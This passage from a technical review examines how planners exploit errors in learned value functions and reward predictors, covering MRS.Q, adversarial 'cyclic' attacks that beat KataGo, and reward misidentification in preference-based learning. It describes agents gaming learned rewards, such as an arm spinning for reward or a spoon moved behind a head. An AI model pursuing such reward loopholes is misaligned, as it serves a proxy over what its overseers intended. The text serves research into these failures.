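With 1,000 sequences, the probability that at least one avoids the dead end is 63 percent for three steps but about one in ten million for ten steps. If every sampled plan ends in the dead end, even a perfect value function cannot help the planner, although an agent that followed the value function one step at a time would succeed. This is one reason planners like TD-MPC2 look only a few steps ahead and take some of their candidate plans from a policy.

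### How search during training makes the estimates worse

The value function in the Rainbow experiment was fixed, so search could lower the score only by selecting plans whose value the function already overestimated. In the MR.Q experiment, search also changed the data the value function learned from, which can inflate its estimates.

The planner gathers the data, but the training target is computed with the policy's actions, so no observed reward corrects the estimates for actions that the planner never takes. Using the planner's action in the target would remove the mismatch, but it would require a separate search for every training example, or 256 searches per update at MR.Q's default settings.

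*TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang et al., 2025) illustrates the mismatch with a small map that has two end states, one of which the value function overrates. Starting from the left, a planner that looks one step ahead always finds the best route, so it never visits the overrated end state and the error remains. An agent that followed its value function without planning would have visited that state early on and corrected the estimate. When the same planner starts from the right, the error leads it to the overrated end state instead of the better one.

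Lin and colleagues compared TD-MPC2's value estimates with the average return its policy obtained over 100 episodes. The estimates were 15 percent too high for a hopping robot with four controls and 231 percent too high for a trotting dog with 36. For a humanoid with 61 controls, they were 746 percent too high in one task and 2,159 percent too high in another. More training did not reliably bring the estimates down in the more complex tasks.

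A short search offers limited protection from errors in the value function. Lin and colleagues prove that looking H steps ahead reduces the worst-case effect of these errors by at least a factor of γ^(H−1), compared with following the value function directly. With three steps and a discount factor γ of 0.99, that factor is 0.98, so the guaranteed reduction is only about 2%.

A planner does not behave like its policy, so Chang and colleagues compared the value estimates with the returns the planner itself obtained. Adding search to MR.Q made its values too high in nearly every task. Search helped only in Ant, the task where the overestimate was smallest. TD-MPC2 generally overestimated less, but its values were still much too high in the five tasks where it did better without search. These results show only a correlation across tasks, but Chang and colleagues also tested the effect of reducing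 the overestimation directly.

### Taking the lowest of ten estimates

Their agent, MRS.Q, has ten value functions and trains each of them on a target that uses the lowest of the ten estimates:

$$r+\gamma\min_{i=1,\dots,10} Q_i\bigl(s',\pi(s')\bigr)$$

It also uses the lowest estimate to score the end of each plan. TD-MPC2 has five value functions but picks two at random, using the lower of their estimates in training and the average in planning.

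Taking the minimum lowers a plan's score more when the value functions disagree more about it. In the earlier example, the familiar plan is worth 10, with an error spread of 0.5, and the unfamiliar plans are worth 8, with a spread of 1.5. The lowest of ten independent estimates is on average 1.54 spreads below the true value, so the familiar plan scores about 9.2 and a typical unfamiliar plan scores 5.7. The highest-scoring of a thousand unfamiliar plans scores only about 8.1, compared with 12.9 under a single predictor, so the planner almost always picks the familiar plan.

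| Agent | Gym | Control Suite | HumanoidBench, no hands | HumanoidBench, with hands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MR.Q, no search | 1.46 | 0.84 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| MR.Q with search | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| TD-MPC2 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| TD-M(PC)² | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| MRS.Q | 1.54 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.58 |

MRS.Q recovered most or all of the performance that MR.Q lost when search was added, and it gained most on the humanoid with hands. On the Control Suite, it still scored slightly below MR.Q without search, which needs much less computation. Chang and colleagues suggest that overestimation does less damage there because rewards are frequent and episodes do not end early.

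Further experiments removed or changed parts of MRS.Q one at a time. Using two value functions instead of ten lowered its score by 0.63 on Gym and 0.40 on the humanoid with hands, but by only 0.04 on the Control Suite. Going from ten to twenty made little difference. MRS.Q also encodes states differently from MR.Q, but restoring MR.Q's encoding slightly raised the HumanoidBench scores, so the new encoding does not explain the gains there.

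In the test that bears on the two mechanisms, the planner averaged the ten estimates to evaluate its plans, but training still used the minimum. The score fell by 0.33 on Gym and 0.19 on the humanoid with hands, so pessimism in training was not enough on its own. The test doesn't fully isolate the effect of how plans are chosen, because a planner that evaluates plans differently also gathers different data.

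Lin and colleagues proposed a different remedy, which produces the TD-M(PC)² agent in the table. They left the planner unchanged and added a penalty to the policy's training for actions that the planner would be unlikely to take. The value function's target is then computed using actions that occur in the data. The change took fewer than ten lines of code and no extra computation. It greatly reduced the overestimation and more than doubled the average score on the humanoid with hands. A version whose policy only copied the planner's actions did almost as well.

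Chang and colleagues object that the planner's choices change much faster during training than the policy's, so copying them could make learning unstable. MRS.Q outscored TD-M(PC)² on all four benchmarks, but the two agents are built on different systems. A fairer comparison applies both remedies to TD-MPC2. Taking the minimum of ten value functions raised its scores by 0.11 on the humanoid with hands and by 0.02 to 0.07 on the other benchmarks. In the table, Lin and colleagues' remedy gains more on Gym (0.21) and the humanoid with hands (0.22) but loses a little on the other two, so neither remedy is clearly better.

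The two mechanisms can also have separate remedies. In *Beyond Policy Alignment*, Boyalakuntla, Liu and Boularias (2026) started from TD-M(PC)² and added a penalty, used only when scoring plans, that lowered a plan's final value when the value functions disagreed about it. To improve the value function's training, they used more observed rewards in each target before relying on the function's own estimate. They also trained the policy to imitate the planner's actions more closely in episodes with high returns. The average score on the hardest balancing task rose from 98 to 387, though results varied widely between runs. The average score on a running task fell from 852 to 658, and scores on several other tasks changed little.

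Caution matters more when the agent cannot gather new data, because it can never visit an overrated state and find out that the estimate was wrong. *Temporal Consistency Improves Generalization in Contextual Offline Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested a planner in this situation, using a value function trained to give lower estimates for actions missing from the data. Planning with these estimates generally helped, particularly when the planner looked only a few steps ahead.

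### Did the searching agents pursue a wrong goal?

None of these experiments identified an outcome that the search consistently pursued. They measured overestimation, which noise or arbitrary outputs can cause as easily as a proxy can. Hallak and colleagues explained one bad choice in Breakout but did not look for a feature that the overrated frames had in common. An agent whose score falls to the level of random play might be competently pursuing a wrong goal or just playing badly.

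Taking the minimum of the ten value functions worked well, which suggests that much of the harm came from errors they did not share. The green-door plan in the earlier example was worth only 3, but every predictor scored it near 14. If the individual scores have a standard deviation of 1.5, the lowest of ten still averages about 11.7, well above the familiar plan's 9.2. If proxies like the green door had caused most of the losses, taking the minimum would probably have helped much less. This evidence isn't conclusive, because taking the minimum also lowers every training target, which slows the growth of overestimates whatever their cause.

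Lin and colleagues noticed that TD-MPC2's humanoid made exaggerated movements, while their own agent moved cautiously. Large movements could be a proxy for reward if the two often occurred together in training. The value function could also overrate these movements because of an arbitrary error that differs between training runs. Lin and colleagues did not test for a proxy. Researchers could do so by checking whether separately trained value functions all overrate the same movements, and whether planners still choose those movements when they earn no reward.

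### Errors that planning repairs

Planning can also make up for a value function's mistakes. In *Goal-conditioned Offline Planning from Curious Exploration*, Bagatella and Martius (2023) let simulated agents explore without a task for the equivalent of about two hours. They used this experience to train value functions that estimate how easily the agent can reach any given goal. They then compared acting through the policy trained with a value function to planning with that same value function and a learned dynamics model. Planning reached more goals in most cases, though it did not help one training method in two of the four environments. The gain was largest when a robot arm had to push an object, a task on which all the policies did badly.

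They attribute the difference to false peaks in the learned values. In a maze, the value function rated one corner above every neighbouring state, although the goal was elsewhere. An agent that always moves to the highest-valued neighbouring state gets stuck in that corner. A peak has depth k if every other state within k steps has a lower value but a state k + 1 steps away has a higher one. Suppose the corner has a value of 0.6, every other state within five steps has a lower value, and a state six steps away has a value of 0.7. The peak then has depth five, so a planner that looks six steps ahead can find the higher-valued state.

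Bagatella and Martius prove that a planner with an exact dynamics model and perfect search always reaches a higher-valued state if it looks further ahead than the deepest false peak. It always fails at a peak of depth k if it looks k or fewer steps ahead. Their own planner looked 15 steps ahead, and in most of their environments, attempts that encountered few peaks too deep for this horizon were more likely to succeed.

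"Higher-valued" here refers to the learned value, so the proof does not guarantee that the next state is any closer to the goal. A planner could leave one overestimated corner only to reach another with an even higher learned value. The proof is therefore compatible with the Atari results. Planning helps if the value function ranks distant states correctly but is wrong about some nearby ones, and it does harm if the search can reach states whose value the function greatly overestimates.

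The training data probably also contributed to the good results. Bagatella and Martius note that the exploration data covered the maze more evenly than a standard set of recordings, which left fewer unfamiliar states where the planner could make errors.

To correct errors beyond the planner's search depth, one experiment used a graph of states that the agent had visited during exploration. Value estimates are usually more accurate over short distances, so the graph included only links between states that the value function rated as close together. Multiplying the estimates along a path then gave the value of a distant goal. This substantially raised the success rate in a maze and in a task that required pressing buttons in the right order. The graph corrects the scores during planning but does not change the value function.

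A planner can instead adjust its value function before each decision. *AMBI* (Gao, Parr and Konidaris, 2026) describes an agent that copies its policy and value function, trains both copies on imagined experience starting from the current state, and then acts with the improved policy. On a humanoid walking task, more of this computation increased the trained agent's returns, and the gains depended strongly on updating the value function as well as the policy. However, like Dreamer 4's training in imagined play, this method could not correct a proxy that the reward predictor had also learned.

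Choosing plans by a learned value sometimes makes hardly any difference. *Beyond Visual Quality* (2026) tested systems that predict a sequence of actions together with the images that should follow. In 64 situations, the researchers generated 16 candidate plans and ran all of them to see which succeeded. Picking a plan at random succeeded 50.2 percent of the time, picking by learned value 51.6 percent, and always picking a successful plan when there was one 59.4 percent. Some candidates succeeded and others failed in only 13 of the situations, so the choice of plan could not affect success in the other 51.

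### Searching for poorly known states

The remedies above steer a planner away from uncertain estimates. During training, seeking them out can be useful, because an agent learns what a poorly known state is really worth by visiting it. *Epistemic Monte Carlo Tree Search* (Oren, Spaan and colleagues, 2022) builds this idea into the tree search used by AlphaZero and MuZero.

Along with the predicted rewards and values, their version passes back up the tree an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is because of limited training data. If the errors are independent, the uncertainty of a path of T steps, expressed as a variance, is

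$$\sum_{j=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{2j}\,\mathrm{Var}[R_j]+\gamma^{2T}\,\mathrm{Var}[V_T]$$

where R_j is the predicted reward at step j and V_T is the predicted value of the final state. The square root of this variance is the path's standard deviation, and the search averages it over all the paths that begin with a given action to get σ. At each branch, it then replaces the action's estimated value q with q + βσ, before adding the usual bonus for actions it has visited less often.

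Suppose a familiar action has q = 5 and σ = 0.5, and an unfamiliar one has q = 4 and σ = 2. With β = 1, their scores are 5.5 and 6, so the search favours the unfamiliar action. With β = −1, the scores are 4.5 and 2, so it favours the familiar one. Oren and colleagues used positive values of β to gather training data and switched the bonus off when evaluating the agent. They suggest, but did not test, negative values for agents that need to be cautious.

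One test was Deep Sea, a grid in which the agent moves down one row at each step and must choose the correct direction every time to reach the reward. Standard AlphaZero and MuZero almost never solve it. A version of MuZero that estimated uncertainty but did not pass it through the search solved a 40-by-40 grid in only two of five runs and never solved a 50-by-50 grid. Passing the uncertainty through the search made learning much faster.

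They also had AlphaZero write short programs in a language with a single instruction, and rewarded it only for a correct program. The harder task was to write a program that outputs its input unchanged, and their method succeeded after far fewer attempts than standard AlphaZero. It did best when it measured novelty by what a program did to the input and output, ignoring the rest of the program's state.

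The measure of novelty would also affect whether such an agent discovers that its value function tracks a proxy. The search would get a bonus for checking whether a new room behind a green door contained apples only if the measure distinguished that room from familiar ones. If the room had no apples, the missing reward could then correct the value function.

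## Attacks on Go programs that combine search with a value network

Most experiments so far compared average scores, whereas an attacker looks for the situations in which a planner does worst. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained such an attacker against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs beat it, yet it won almost all its games against KataGo.

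KataGo has the same basic design as AlphaZero, and its value network estimates the chance of winning. It searches with the exact rules of the game, so a faulty dynamics model cannot explain its losses. Wang and colleagues estimate that it plays better than any human when it searches more than about 128 positions per move.

### The ring that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19-by-19 grid. Neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to the group are its *liberties*. A player captures an enemy group by filling its last liberty.

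KataGo misjudges large groups that form a closed ring around some of the opponent's stones, and its network can rate them as safe even when nothing can save them. A ring is no safer than any other group. An opponent who surrounds it from outside and fills its liberties captures all of it, which can decide the game.

David Wu, who created KataGo, suggested to Wang and colleagues that the network counts some liberties more than once. Information about liberties spreads from stone to stone through the network's layers. In a ring, this information can travel all the way around, and the network cannot detect that it has returned to a stone already counted. A commenter on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, an online discussion of the attack, argues that training would not correct this because a rule that handled large rings would probably be more complex and harder to learn, and large rings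 whose safety is in doubt probably arise in fewer than 0.1 percent of games.

The double counting is a hypothesis, but Wang and colleagues tested directly whether the ring causes the error. They changed one or two stones to break the ring in each position, without affecting the winner or the best next move. Many versions of KataGo, evaluating the boards without search, gave very different estimates for the original and altered positions. Breaking the ring also had a strong effect on two or three channels of one layer of the network, and later training on ring positions altered the same channels. Nobody had identified such a feature for AlphaZero's errors in small solved games.

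### Training an opponent to bring it about

Wang and colleagues kept KataGo fixed and trained the attacker on only its own moves from about a million games against KataGo. The attacker also used tree search. When the search reached KataGo's turn, the attacker drew a move from KataGo's policy network, which it could query without seeing the weights. Because the attacker started from random play, the researchers first matched it against early, weak versions of KataGo, then stronger ones, and finally versions that searched more.

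The first attacker won 99.9 percent of its games against KataGo playing without search. It secured one corner and left scattered stones in the areas that KataGo dominated. A game of Go ends when both players pass. KataGo passed too early, the attacker passed in reply, and because of the scattered stones, those areas did not count as KataGo's territory. KataGo had trained under the same scoring rules. In 250 of these games, KataGo's value network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5 percent after its last move, but KataGo won only three of them.

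A small amount of search stopped this attack. When KataGo searched eight positions per move, the attacker won 15 percent of games, or 88 percent if it also simulated KataGo's search. When KataGo searched 32 positions, the attacker could no longer win. KataGo's loss was only two passes away, so even a short search could reach the end of the game and use the true score.

Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing early, and trained a new attacker. It won by capturing ring-shaped groups of KataGo's stones, a weakness they had not known about.

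| Positions KataGo searched per move | Rule against early passing | Games | Cyclic attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | No | 50 | 72% |

The fall from 82 to 72 percent could be chance, since the last two rows cover only 50 games each, but the fall from 97.3 percent is too large to be chance. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on a high-end home computer. Training the attacker took about 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo.

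In one game that the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning was above 90 percent before the tenth move. At move 20 the attacker began a small group in one corner that looked dead. KataGo surrounded it, and the surrounding stones joined into a ring. From move 74 the attacker enclosed the ring over more than a hundred moves. KataGo could have saved its stones at any time before move 189, with moves that a player with only a few months' experience might have found, but it played elsewhere and lost them.

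### How the evaluation fails during a game

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent. The estimate then collapsed, often one move before the capture. In some games it swung sharply up and down before it consistently predicted a loss. The attacker's estimates changed more slowly and were less confident.

A simplified example shows how a search can keep such an error for so long. Suppose KataGo considers ignoring the ring and examines 1,000 continuations. In 990 of them, the search stops before the capture and the value network returns 0.99. In the other ten, the search gets past the capture, and the network returns 0.01 because there is no longer a ring to misjudge. The average is 0.98, so ignoring the ring still looks like a winning choice. But the ten low values are evidence that the capture is a good move for the opponent, so the search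 examines it more often and the average soon falls. We would expect this process to produce an estimate that stays high for a hundred moves and then collapses.

How much search the program needs should therefore depend on how many moves away the capture is. Wang and colleagues compared 25 lost games in which KataGo searched relatively little with 25 in which it searched ten million positions per move. The capture came an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game in the first set, and 8.4 moves after it in the second. The attacker had trained against opponents that searched up to 131,072 positions per move and had probably learned to prefer deeper traps.

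Another test used ten board positions from games that KataGo had lost to an earlier, weaker attacker. In each, KataGo had missed its last chance to win while searching 1,600 positions per move. It chose a winning move in two of the ten when it searched 5,000 positions, in five when it searched 50,000, and in eight when it searched 500,000. In five board positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, it still chose a losing move after searching a billion.

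### A wrong concept or an unexamined move?

These results are consistent with the value network having learned a wrong concept of safety, and with the search repeating that error whenever it stops a line before the capture. But KataGo might also lose because its search never explores the decisive moves. As the chess examples showed, a policy prior can keep a search away from a winning move even when the value network is accurate.

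Some evidence supports this alternative. According to *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024), a later study by many of the same researchers, cyclic attacks are more likely to succeed when KataGo spends less of its search near the ring. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned to carry out several of the attacks by hand. Against one improved version of KataGo, he failed many times before winning a game in which the final threat to the ring also served another purpose. Tseng and colleagues suggest that this double threat made KataGo less likely to examine the follow-up moves against the ring. The trained attacker that Pelrine was imitating did not seem to use such threats.

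The network misjudges rings even without any search, so unexamined moves cannot be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues found a similar error in another Go program after it searched 512 positions. On a small board that Black was winning, the program gave White a 79.9 percent chance of winning. When they changed one stone to break the ring, that figure fell to 1.7 percent. After searching 2,048 positions, the program also judged the original board correctly, giving White a 6.5 percent chance.

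The two explanations are also connected, because the search is unlikely to examine moves that would save the ring if the network rates the ring as safe. It is therefore well established that the network learned a wrong concept, but not what share of the losses is due to a poorly directed search. Researchers could test the explanations separately by combining the original policy and search with a value network trained on rings, much as Boige and colleagues swapped value networks in Connect Four. They could also force the search to examine the saving move and check whether the search's estimate changes.

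### Other programs and human players

The cyclic attacker was trained only against KataGo, and its search assumed that the opponent would move like KataGo. It still won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs, at settings where both were probably stronger than any human. Even these low rates are surprising for a program that loses to human beginners.

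People did much better, because they could adapt the plan to each program. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. Pelrine also won after giving it the enormous advantage of nine extra stones at the start, and beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each searched 100,000 positions per move. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (2023), a plain-language account of the research, describes the same weakness in Fine Art, another strong program. Wu, quoted in Scientific American, calls such programs "superhuman on average" but not "superhuman in the worst cases".

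Separately trained programs make the same error, which is evidence that estimation noise did not cause it. These programs share much of their design and training method, so either could be the cause.

### Training against the attack

In December 2022, Wu began starting about 0.08 percent of KataGo's practice games from positions with rings, and the share later grew to a few tenths of a percent. This worked against the existing attacker, which won none of 400 games against the May 2023 version with search. After Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions and 17.5 percent at 100,000, still by capturing rings.

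Tseng and colleagues attacked two later versions of KataGo. A retrained cyclic attacker won 65 percent of games against the December 2023 version when KataGo searched 4,096 positions. Another attacker found a different weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture at once. That attack won 91 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions, but its win rate fell quickly beyond about 1,000, probably because the loss follows within a few moves.

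Wu added examples of both attacks to the training data. By May 2024, the cyclic attacker's win rate against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move had fallen from 65 to 3 percent, and the attacker that exploited the two-stone gift no longer won. Tseng and colleagues responded with an attacker that builds a larger, oblong ring. Adapting it from an earlier attacker took less than 1 percent of the computing power used to train that version of KataGo, or 9 percent including the earlier attacker's own training.

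| Defended program | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 positions | At 65,536 positions |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 59% | 42% |

The attackers in the two rows differ, so the higher rates in the second row do not show that KataGo had become easier to beat. Against the December 2023 version at 65,536 positions, the attacker with the larger ring won 35 percent of games, while its predecessor won 27 percent. A low win rate may only mean that training has not yet found a good attack.

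The third row comes from an experiment by Tseng and colleagues, who alternately trained KataGo and its attacker. In each round, 18 percent of KataGo's training games were against the latest attacker, and KataGo soon won more than 95 percent of those games when it searched 256 positions. The final attacker still beat it with a slightly different ring. The defence did offer some protection, since a new attacker trained from an early starting point won 81 percent of games when KataGo searched 512 positions but only 4 percent when it searched 4,096.

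This result is worse than in CoinRun, where a small share of varied levels helped a great deal. The main difference is probably the variety of the examples rather than their number. Each round showed KataGo many games with similar rings, and it learned to handle that kind of ring without learning the general rule. A human player would defend against all the variations in almost the same way.

Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the network's design caused the flaw. KataGo used a convolutional network, which combines information from neighbouring points layer by layer, as in Wu's explanation. They instead trained a program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. It reached roughly the level of top professionals, but an attacker adapted to it won 78 percent of games at 65,536 positions. The flaw can therefore occur without convolution. Tseng and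 colleagues suspect that it comes from self-play training, in which a program meets only opponents that misjudge rings in the same way.

*Beyond the Board*, a summary of the study, notes that attacking programs with these defences took more computing power than attacking the undefended program. In the nine-round experiment, however, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defences, which limited how many kinds of attack KataGo could learn from.

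No test published in 2025 or 2026 seems to show a Go program that withstands newly trained attackers, though a recent one would be easy to miss. Since May 2024, KataGo's developers have released larger networks that Tseng and colleagues did not attack in their 2024 study, and in 2026 the developers added support for transformers. The newer networks may be harder for attackers to beat, but greater strength in ordinary games is not evidence of that. Tseng and colleagues' transformer program became more vulnerable to the original attack as it improved.

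### Steering by an opponent and steering by the planner

The attacker was mostly responsible for leading KataGo into the positions that KataGo misjudged. It built the inner group, let KataGo surround it, and arranged the board so that completing the ring was a natural move. KataGo then chose overrated plans, repeatedly playing elsewhere when it needed to save the ring. But this does not show that its search had steered toward rings because the value network overrated them.

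Large rings are rare in ordinary games, which suggests that KataGo's search does not favor building them. This would be expected in a two-player game, because the search also chooses moves for a simulated opponent and picks those that look worst for KataGo. If the network overrates a position for KataGo, the simulated opponent will tend to avoid it. A robot that plans alone has no such opponent in its search, so we cannot use the Go results to estimate how often its search would lead it to overrated states.

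KataGo also kept playing to win. It lost games because its value network misjudged which groups were safe, but it did not give up winning chances to make rings of stones. The attacks therefore show a systematic error that a very large search can fail to correct, but they do not show that the planner pursued a wrong goal.

Comparing versions of KataGo could test whether its search ever steers play toward the error. Researchers could have the version from before December 2022 and a later, ring-trained version play the same ordinary opponents, and count how often each builds a large ring when another move is at least as good. If the older version did so more often, its search would be steering it toward positions that its value network overrates.

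## Reward predictors learned from human judgments

KataGo's value network misjudged rings, but the rules of Go still determined who had won. Many tasks, such as scrambling an egg well, have no rule that defines success, so designers collect people's judgments of an agent's behaviour and train a reward predictor to reproduce them. If the predictor learns to reward only a proxy for what people wanted, the agent pursues that proxy, and there is no true reward to correct it.

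### Learning from comparisons

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed that this method works for complex tasks. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and picks the better one. The reward predictor gives each step of a clip a reward. If these add up to S₁ for the first clip and S₂ for the second, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

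$$P(1\succ 2)=\frac{e^{S_1}}{e^{S_1}+e^{S_2}}$$

If one clip's total is one point higher than the other's, the predictor gives a 73 percent probability that the person will prefer it, and a lead of three points raises this to 95 percent. Training adjusts the predictor until these probabilities fit the person's choices. Only the difference between the totals matters, so if something is the same in every clip, the comparisons contain no information about how much the person cares about it.

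A policy trains on the predicted rewards while the predictor is still learning, and the next clips that people compare show the policy's latest behaviour. With 700 human comparisons, the simulated robots did nearly as well as robots trained on the true reward.

Christiano and colleagues also tried collecting all the comparisons at the beginning of training, and the agents did badly. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and kept up extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. According to the researchers, the policy's behaviour changes during training, so a predictor trained only on early clips captures just part of the true reward. A program made the comparisons in this experiment using the game's real score, so human error played no role.

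### Training against a frozen predictor

Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, tested more directly what happens when the predictor stops learning. Their agents played nine Atari games, first imitating an expert's games and then training on predicted rewards while the predictor learned from up to 6,800 comparisons. The researchers then froze the predictor from the most successful run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

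The new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents that had trained alongside a changing predictor, even though a finished predictor might be expected to make learning easier. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Ibarz and colleagues plotted one run of each of these three games. In each run, the predicted reward rose sharply during training while the game score plummeted.

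Ibarz and colleagues also compared predicted and true rewards on the behaviour of successful agents. In most games the two matched reasonably well, especially when added up over 1,000 steps. The match was looser over 25 steps, and they suggest that agents can exploit rewards that come at slightly the wrong time. For example, if a predictor rewarded approaching a treasure instead of picking it up, an agent could earn more by approaching it repeatedly.

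When the predictor kept learning, exploitation did not last. Once an agent regularly did something that earned undeserved reward, clips of that behaviour appeared in the comparisons and were judged worse. The experiment does not show whether the loopholes came from proxies or from arbitrary errors, because it used only one frozen predictor per game, and a second predictor trained on the same game might have had different loopholes.

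Some of the other agents learned from real people and failed for a different reason. In Pong and Breakout, the people prioritized hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worth dropping the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge, they penalized deaths, which the game score does not, and the agent became passive. These failures are misspecification rather than misgeneralization, because the predictors had learned what the labels rewarded.

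### Accurate predictors that reward the wrong thing

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) identified some of the features that a predictor wrongly rewards. They use the term *reward misidentification* for cases where a predictor has low error on new comparisons like those it was trained on, but a policy trained on its rewards performs badly.

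The experiments used three simulated tasks: a jointed arm reaching a target, a robot feeding a person with a spoon, and a robot scratching an itch on a person's arm. A program made the comparisons using the true reward, and the predictor could observe everything that the true reward depended on. The predictor trained on 52,326 comparisons. That is exactly the number of pairs that 324 recordings can form, so the behaviour in the data was probably less varied than one would expect from the number of comparisons.

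The researchers trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward, and evaluated each policy with both rewards. In the table, the figure for the policy trained on the learned reward comes first.

| Task | Predictor's accuracy on held-out comparisons | Predicted reward | True reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | 96.6% | 45.0 / 3.4 | −42.7 / −5.6 | 10% / 83% |
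| Feeding | 97.6% | 277.2 / 124.0 | −27.4 / 128.9 | 60% / 99% |
| Scratching | 92.8% | 16.6 / 10.3 | −47.2 / 248.4 | 1% / 97% |

In every task, the predictor gave the worse policy the higher reward. These policies therefore did poorly because they had found behaviour that the predictor rewarded more than doing the task, not because they had failed to learn.

The reaching arm folded itself up and spun very fast. Rotation speed did not affect the true reward, but the two were slightly correlated in the training data, so the predictor gave speed a small positive weight. Suppose the predictor adds 0.01 points for each unit of speed. If speeds in the recordings differ by at most 5 units, the weight changes a step's predicted reward by no more than 0.05 and seldom affects which clip scores higher. But an arm spinning at 500 units gains 5 points at every step. A test on held-out recordings would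 hardly detect such a weight, because the recordings contain no arms spinning that fast.

The feeding robot's predictor misused a relevant feature. In most recordings the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so moving it toward the back of the head usually brought it closer to the mouth. The predictor learned to reward this backward movement itself, and the robot moved the spoon toward the back of the person's head and even behind it. The scratching robot's predictor had a similar bias and also favoured movement of two particular joints. That robot turned the last section of its arm in circles near the itch.

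Tien and colleagues also changed what the predictor could observe. In the reaching task, the policy improved almost in proportion to the number of irrelevant features they removed. Removing them did not help the feeding robot, whose main error involved a relevant feature. In the scratching task, removing irrelevant features was not enough, nor was more data or a larger network. Performance improved greatly when they added an input that directly indicated whether the robot had just scratched the itch.

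When the feeding robot's reward predictor could no longer observe the food, the robot's success rate fell from 97 to 4 percent. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward, also without observing the food, succeeded 99 percent of the time. The predictor therefore needed information that the policy did not, much as critics need more information than policies do.

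Accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted the policy's behaviour poorly. When the simulated person made inconsistent choices, some predictors with 99.5 percent accuracy led to worse behaviour than predictors with 98.5 percent accuracy that had trained on less data. The researchers also penalized the policy for leaving familiar situations, using another learned network to detect unfamiliar ones. The policy exploited that network's errors too, which made its performance even worse.

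These results are closer to goal misgeneralization in a predictor than the Atari and Go results are. The features that the predictors overrated are identifiable, they accompanied reward in training, and the policies pursued them skilfully. The evidence is strongest for the reaching arm, because removing the irrelevant features largely fixed the problem.

### From trained policies to planners

Ibarz and colleagues and Tien and colleagues used the reward predictor to train their agents, not to plan ahead. Training selected for the predictor's errors because each update made behaviour with a high predicted reward more likely, whether or not the prediction was right. A planner selects for such errors when it chooses an action.

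A planner choosing between the two feeding policies' movements would follow the predictor's ranking, 277 against 124, and pick the worse one. This would happen however accurate the predictor was on other comparisons.

Whether a planner would consider such a movement depends on its search. An arm may need many steps to build up a fast spin, and a planner that looks three steps ahead might never find that spinning raises the predicted reward. The planner would also need a dynamics model that predicts the spin correctly. A policy can find the same behaviour by trial and error over a million steps of training.

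A planner could be more exposed in other ways. Its search could find an overrated plan the first time anyone uses the planner, whereas a policy's behaviour changes gradually in training, which gives people time to notice. But a planner would use a corrected predictor at its next decision, while a policy would need further training. Bakshi and Bose's drawer-opening arm planned with scores learned from a person's comparisons, but their experiment did not identify a feature that the planner pursued, whereas Tien and colleagues identified one for policies.

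### Searching through a language model's partial solutions

Some language models solve mathematics problems by searching with a learned predictor. The model writes a solution one step at a time, and the predictor scores each partial solution. An *outcome value model* estimates the probability that the partial solution will lead to a correct answer. A *process reward model* estimates whether the steps so far are correct. In *beam search*, the language model proposes several next steps for each partial solution, and the search keeps the highest-scoring ones. The result of adding a step to the text is known exactly, so the search needs no dynamics model that could introduce errors.

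People can label the steps used to train such a predictor, but automatic labels are cheaper. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, used only automatic labels, so their results concern search with a learned predictor and not mistakes in human judgment.

They compared beam search with repeated sampling, in which the language model writes many separate solutions. They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution was correct. On a set of school-level problems, search with a process reward model was more than 20 points ahead when each method produced one solution. It was behind by the time each method had produced 16 solutions, and about 5 points behind at 32. On harder competition problems, repeated sampling overtook search with an outcome value model at four solutions.

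The gap depended on how difficult and familiar the problems were. The table gives the coverage of search minus that of repeated sampling, in percentage points. For the last row, the researchers left the hardest level out of the training data.

| Competition problems | Outcome value model, 1 solution | 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest level | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
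| Hardest level | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Hardest level, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

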